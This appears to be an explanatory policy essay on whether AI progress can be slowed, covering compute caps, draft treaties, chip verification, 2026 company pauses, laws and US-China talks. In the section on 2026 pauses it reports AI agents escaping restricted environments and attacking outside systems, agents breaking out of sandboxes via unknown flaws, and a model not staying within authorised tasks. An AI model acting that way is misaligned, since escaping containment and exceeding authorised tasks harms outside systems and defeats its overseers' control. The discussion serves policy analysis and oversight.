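MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of ability, it measures how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median is a 16-fold drop per year, and an average that gives some levels more weight is 60-fold. The author expects about a 20-fold drop over the following year, with an 80% chance that it will be between 2-fold and 200-fold. These figures describe how much less compute followers need to match a level that someone has already reached, which may be easier than going beyond it.

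Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". It would be irresponsible to plan around a single number.

### How long a compute cap would last

Suppose governments set a fixed cap on training compute and everyone obeys it. If training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run at the cap achieves what would have taken 9 times as much compute at the start. With a sixfold gain each year, the figure is 36 times.

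Suppose that reaching a dangerous level of AI capability with today's methods would take 100 times the compute the cap allows. The table shows when developers reach that level. The no-cap column assumes that they start from the same point as under the cap and that the compute in their largest runs grows fivefold each year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Equivalent compute after two years | Danger level reached with a cap | Danger level reached without a cap | Time gained |
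|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times the cap | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.6 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 20 times | 400 times | 1.5 years | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |

In this example, a fixed cap therefore gains a few years at best, and perhaps only a few months. Governments could gain more time by lowering the cap as methods improve. To offset a threefold improvement each year, they would have to cut the cap to a third of its level every year, leaving about 1% of the original after four years. As the cap fell, they would have to monitor smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

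A cap might also slow efficiency gains. The Epoch newsletter describes an experiment in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements help mainly in larger training runs, developers who can't make their runs larger will gain less from them. Developers also use strong models to produce training data for weaker ones, and a cap would limit the supply of stronger models for this purpose.

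But according to the newsletter, AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, so progress does not always depend on larger training runs. Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer, which a cap on training does not restrict.

### Proposals for coordinated limits

Aguirre proposed hard caps on the compute used to train a model and the speed at which it runs. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Existing models would stay in use, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

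The ban would stop most serious work on general AI. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, which is 66 times the limit of 10²⁴. If training became three times as efficient each year, a legal training run could match GPT-5's in almost four years. If it became six times as efficient each year, that would take a little over two.

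For this reason Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or that would undermine the treaty's inspections, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council and put pressure on countries outside the treaty, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. The limits would stay until researchers had a record of several years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, which could take decades.

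The draft would require anyone who owns more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to move them to monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, 16 of them would need five years to reach the banned level. But they would pass 10²² FLOP, the level at which the owner needs approval, in less than three weeks, and inspectors might never know. Sixty groups of 16 chips, linked over the internet, could reach the banned level in about a month if they lost no efficiency. Researchers are steadily improving this kind of distributed training, and the draft would restrict that research too.

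Licensing is a milder option. A government would let a company train a powerful system once it judged the company's precautions adequate. One country can do this alone, but its licences don't bind foreign rivals. The middle tier of the draft treaty is in effect an international licence.

Other proposals concern only the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests ways to enforce American export rules, such as asking buyers at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips. It adds that the same methods could later support an international agreement. Peter Barnett would also discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. He argues that such steps impose little burden now and would keep a halt possible, but that if a government waits for clear evidence of danger, the chips may already have spread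 too widely. This is a good argument for tracking chips, even for people who don't expect to want a halt.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence, such as sharing information, and adding restrictions later.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as visiting declared data centres, counting the chips, and installing cameras to check that nobody removes any. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for agreements on AI, and seven of them include on-site inspectors. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), physical inspection is possible now, but it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

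Chips could also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and someone who extracts the key could make a different machine answer in the chip's place.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. AI Impacts observed that a data centre training an AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that owners log every job. Inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs to check the log, then work out whether the unexplained time was enough for a secret training run.

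Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and its log accounts for 6.9 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip, the missing 300,000 chip-hours would allow about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of what the draft treaty bans. Three such months would exceed the limit, so the log has to be very nearly complete. Both sides would also have to trust the computers that rerun the jobs, because the code may contain commercial or military secrets.

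Another method limits how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group could still answer users' questions, which takes little data transfer, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors have physical access. They are less hopeful about identifying training from a data centre's electricity use, since a government could disguise it.

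Most of the more sophisticated methods are not ready. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of those they reviewed would take years of research and development, but they thought engineers might design and test one kind of secure monitoring device for existing chips in under two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level aims to detect active deception. The framework's designers say this level is not yet feasible.

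Inspectors also can't check chips they don't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so checks on how people use AI would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant group of chips. Verifying limits on research would depend on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. These might work while the number of skilled researchers is small, but they would be much less useful if AI systems did the research.

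The only reliable option left for governments that don't trust the monitoring is to switch off the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the machines have no power. This needs no new technology, but everyone would lose the use of those chips.

### Objections to limits

Even perfect inspection would not stop a country from breaking a treaty openly. A government could expel the inspectors and start a large training run in a data centre it already has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might leave other countries little time to respond. If the treaty instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke it might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would have to give up most of its current use of AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, which makes it easier for countries to accept the treaty but also to break it.

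A treaty strict enough to work would also give governments a great deal of power. They would know where all the large computers are and what people run on them, and they would track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever controls the first obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could dominate everyone else. That reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under the monitoring for a long time before it prevented anything. Either way, smaller countries might object to rules set by the two powers that already lead in AI.

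The benefits people would lose in a halt are hard to estimate. Patients could still use today's AI systems, but would miss any treatments that more capable ones might have found. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies that loss. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could reasonably reject a halt that might last decades.

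Finally, limits could make progress more sudden when they end. Suppose the chips available to the largest developer triple each year during a five-year cap. When the cap ends, that developer can train a model with 243 times as much compute as its last one, and nobody will have studied the systems in between. Methods that seemed only slightly better in small training runs might also prove far better in large ones.

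Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production or by raising the cap in steps. If they tripled the cap every six months, the same increase would take two and a half years. Raising it in steps works only if the treaty survives until the last one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, as perhaps the closest precedent. START let either side withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. If a major power used the same clause to leave an AI treaty, its rivals would have the chips for a much larger training run and a strong reason to start one.

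## What happened when companies and governments tried to slow AI

No treaty limits how powerful AI may become, but since 2023 campaigners, companies and lawmakers have tried to slow its development in smaller ways. These attempts test the inevitability claim. If its strong form holds for AI, a company that can train a more powerful model will do so whatever its leaders prefer, and a company that holds back will soon lose its position to competitors.

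### From a pause to "pacing"

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No company agreed to stop, and no government forced one to. In July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

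The letter failed, though the pause might not have hurt OpenAI much. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, and no model overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena until March 2024, about six months after the pause would have ended. OpenAI still did not promise to pause. The episode is good evidence that companies did not want to commit to a pause, but it doesn't show whether they would have kept to one.

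Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later gave a different reason for ignoring the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He compared using the models of 2023 to learn how to control later ones to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about safety research, but it doesn't apply to people who wanted the time to write laws.

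In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. No government adopted the ban. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a similar bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Sanders had treated the arrival of AI as a given in his October 2025 lecture, so his view of what Congress could do seems to have changed quickly.

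AI companies also began to discuss slowing down, usually on the condition that others did too. In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said in the same week that no single company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some outsiders doubted that Anthropic meant it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

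In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He used "pacing" to mean leaving enough time to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm it, rather than halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

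Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where these agreements might be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States.

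Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thought companies should police themselves without asking permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous and hostile account of Anthropic's proposals. He also said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

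The American and Chinese governments, whose support Amodei most needed, were not interested. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Amodei clarified how far he would go in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, which called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the concern about authoritarian states seems to apply only to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would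 support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If Amodei would, his objection is about trust between rivals, which verification could help to address. Otherwise, he would still object to a pause even under a perfect treaty.

### A promise to pause, withdrawn

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. It replaced the promise with published safety plans and regular reports on risk.

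This is the best evidence for the inevitability claim in the companies' own behaviour. A company that many people had joined because of its caution concluded that it could not hold itself to an unconditional promise to pause while rivals kept going. The reasoning assumes that an additional careful builder adds little to the danger, or even reduces it. It also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is probably when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

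Pauses happened anyway, within months.

### The pauses of 2026

During tests and training in 2026, AI agents at more than one company escaped their restricted environments and reached or attacked outside computer systems. OpenAI responded first. In August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The two-week pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

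OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September and was broader. It covered the training and testing of the company's most capable models and much of their internal use. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after stopping, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

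OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, a rival that wanted to match the pause could have believed that it was still in effect. Outsiders also had limited means of checking what OpenAI had done during the pause. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the ones that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified this.

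OpenAI also shelved a finished product. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the tasks it was authorised to do. Shelving a model keeps it from customers, but the developer can still learn from it or use it in research.

Anthropic similarly delayed or paused some of its work. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei told critics in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. In August, Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then postponed the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data) from November to January 2027.

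Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it does what its developers intend. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

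| Company and date | What it held back | How long | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | General release of Mythos | Four months, by Amodei's account | Use by selected organisations |
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks | Other training |
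| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and much internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects and sales |

On 9 November, when pretraining of its next model was already on hold, Anthropic released new versions of its two most advanced models and cut their price by 20%, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). Anthropic now says it will hold back further frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

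Anthropic is also trying out a rule for recursive self-improvement. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model in research to make the next one more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If AI could one day build its successor almost at once, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations of models a year, while a 90-day wait would allow four. The voluntary rule would therefore do little to limit very fast self-improvement, though it gives people some time to study each model.

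These pauses contradict the idea that competition prevents companies from stopping. The companies paused without a treaty, and in Anthropic's case without an emergency. But every company intended to resume, and most paused to fix specific problems. The pauses were much more like the recombinant DNA moratorium than like Italy's decision to close its nuclear plants.

### Whether rivals followed

In August OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training, but each was responding to its own problems, and they had not agreed to stop together. Google seems to have kept going in the autumn. Freedom Bunker counts four releases of Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Chinese developers published new models almost every month of the year.

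Amodei thinks restraint can spread without an agreement. He asks people who take a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few recruits have named a practice, he says, the other companies become much more interested in it. This is the reverse of Dafoe's competitive selection, because competition for staff rewards caution. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

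The clearest case of one company copying another is OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, which came soon after Anthropic's. Mowshowitz says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Companies can copy each other this way when a practice requires little sacrifice and impresses recruits, but competition for recruits seems less likely to lead a rival to stop training for six months.

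Some people inside the companies also want to go slower than their employers do. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). That same week, the company reported that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked.

One obstacle is that the companies can't see what their rivals are doing. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's second one, OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In an assurance game, where each company would hold back if it were confident the others would too, this uncertainty alone can keep them from doing so.

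OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explains that OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and would publish its own scores. This could help build trust, because a company that slowed down could use its scores to prove it, provided outsiders could check them. But companies would first have to agree on the thresholds. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it difficult to get every leading developer to agree.

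### Whether pausing cost the companies their position

OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, OpenAI's 11 days used up about 12% of it and Anthropic's six weeks about 47%. If only one company had to wait, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most or all of such a lead.

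These are upper estimates, because engineers can use the delay to prepare data, repair software and test smaller models, which may make the later training go better. A six-week delay in starting training might therefore delay the finished model by only three weeks.

Critics doubt that the November delay was a sacrifice. One said on social media that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as moral restraint. In late October, Anthropic had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, describing it as protection against theft. The disclosure doesn't show which account is right, but it shows that the company did not invent the delay for the essay.

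Investors seemed unworried. They bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares on 19 November, after the company had disclosed the postponement in its prospectus. On the day of the second essay, the price rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). But a share price depends on more than one training run, and investors may have liked other news in the essay, such as how quickly Claude was helping Anthropic write software that it used to buy.

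It is too early to draw a conclusion. Models reach customers months after training starts, so any setback from the November delay will not appear until well into 2027. Nobody knows what either company would have released without its pauses. Some of their pauses overlapped, so comparing the two companies could hide a loss they shared. The pace of progress was also changing. Freedom Bunker reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A company could lose several weeks in such a year and still look faster than it did the year before.

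The companies' own statements are weak evidence, since a firm that wants credit for restraint, or binding rules for everyone, has a reason to say that restraint was expensive. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of using safety to handicap smaller competitors. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he says that Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, when leading models now use about 10²⁷. If he has described the lobbying correctly, this is a fair objection to the threshold, but it doesn't show that the six-week delay was fake.

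Researchers will have better evidence if embedded evaluators can publish when each company's training runs started and stopped. They could then see whether a company that paused fell further behind Google, and whether it recovered. The evidence so far suggests that a company can stop for days or weeks and remain among the leaders, but nobody has tested a year-long pause.

### Laws that set conditions

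Governments have passed many rules about AI, but most tell developers how to build or use it without stopping them from doing so. A developer can obey a law that requires it to publish a safety plan and still train the largest model it can afford. Only a few measures let an official block a model or a sale.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It also requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission can also make the developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, though the developer could still train the model and sell it elsewhere.

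The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. A law that took effect that July postponed most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were late. It also wanted to reduce the burden on European firms, so competition was part of the reason for the delay.

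In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The order changed the product but had no visible effect on AI development.

US states have gone further than Congress. The lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws about transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, which would have forbidden the release of models that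 posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The federal government has preferred voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking officials to design a voluntary framework for advanced AI, according to EM360Tech (2026). In September, after meeting the heads of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, he announced the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies that sign it promise internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

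Congress may soon change course. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, starting in January 2027, and 56% of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The FRONTIER Act, a bill with supporters in both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". Neither this bill nor the Sanders bill is law, and Trump could veto either.

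The newest federal law will probably speed AI up. On 3 December Trump signed a bill that makes it quicker to get permission for energy projects and other infrastructure, including data centres. The bill requires new data centres to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply, according to WHDH's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Local voters, by contrast, passed more than 40 ballot measures in November to restrict data centres. A developer can build somewhere else, but if enough places refuse, the supply of compute will grow more slowly.

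### Measures that stop sales

The strongest American restrictions apply to foreigners. Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of its most advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and it has tightened or loosened the rules several times since. It now allows some sales under licence, including sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. The controls stop some sales, but their purpose is to keep the United States ahead. They slow China while American development continues, so they are weak evidence that anyone can restrain AI as a whole.

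It is also unclear how much the controls have slowed China. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are usually no more than six to twelve months behind American ones. The lag might have been shorter without the controls, or the controls might have pushed Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently and to develop their own.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted much more directly. Citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. A government can evidently stop a large group of people from using a model at short notice, at least when one company controls access to it. The department could not have done the same with an open-weight model.

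### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described the agreement in almost the same words, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". Both governments described an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", but neither mentioned a limit on development.

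Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China would continue their dialogue on AI there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* says the American aims included sharing ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgement in control. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. At a summit in the same city that week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

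A spoken understanding about military decisions would not slow AI development, even if both countries kept to it. The incident channel could still be useful, because a government that quickly learns an attack came from a runaway system may be less likely to retaliate. In November 2024, Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden on a narrower point, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that agreement in writing.
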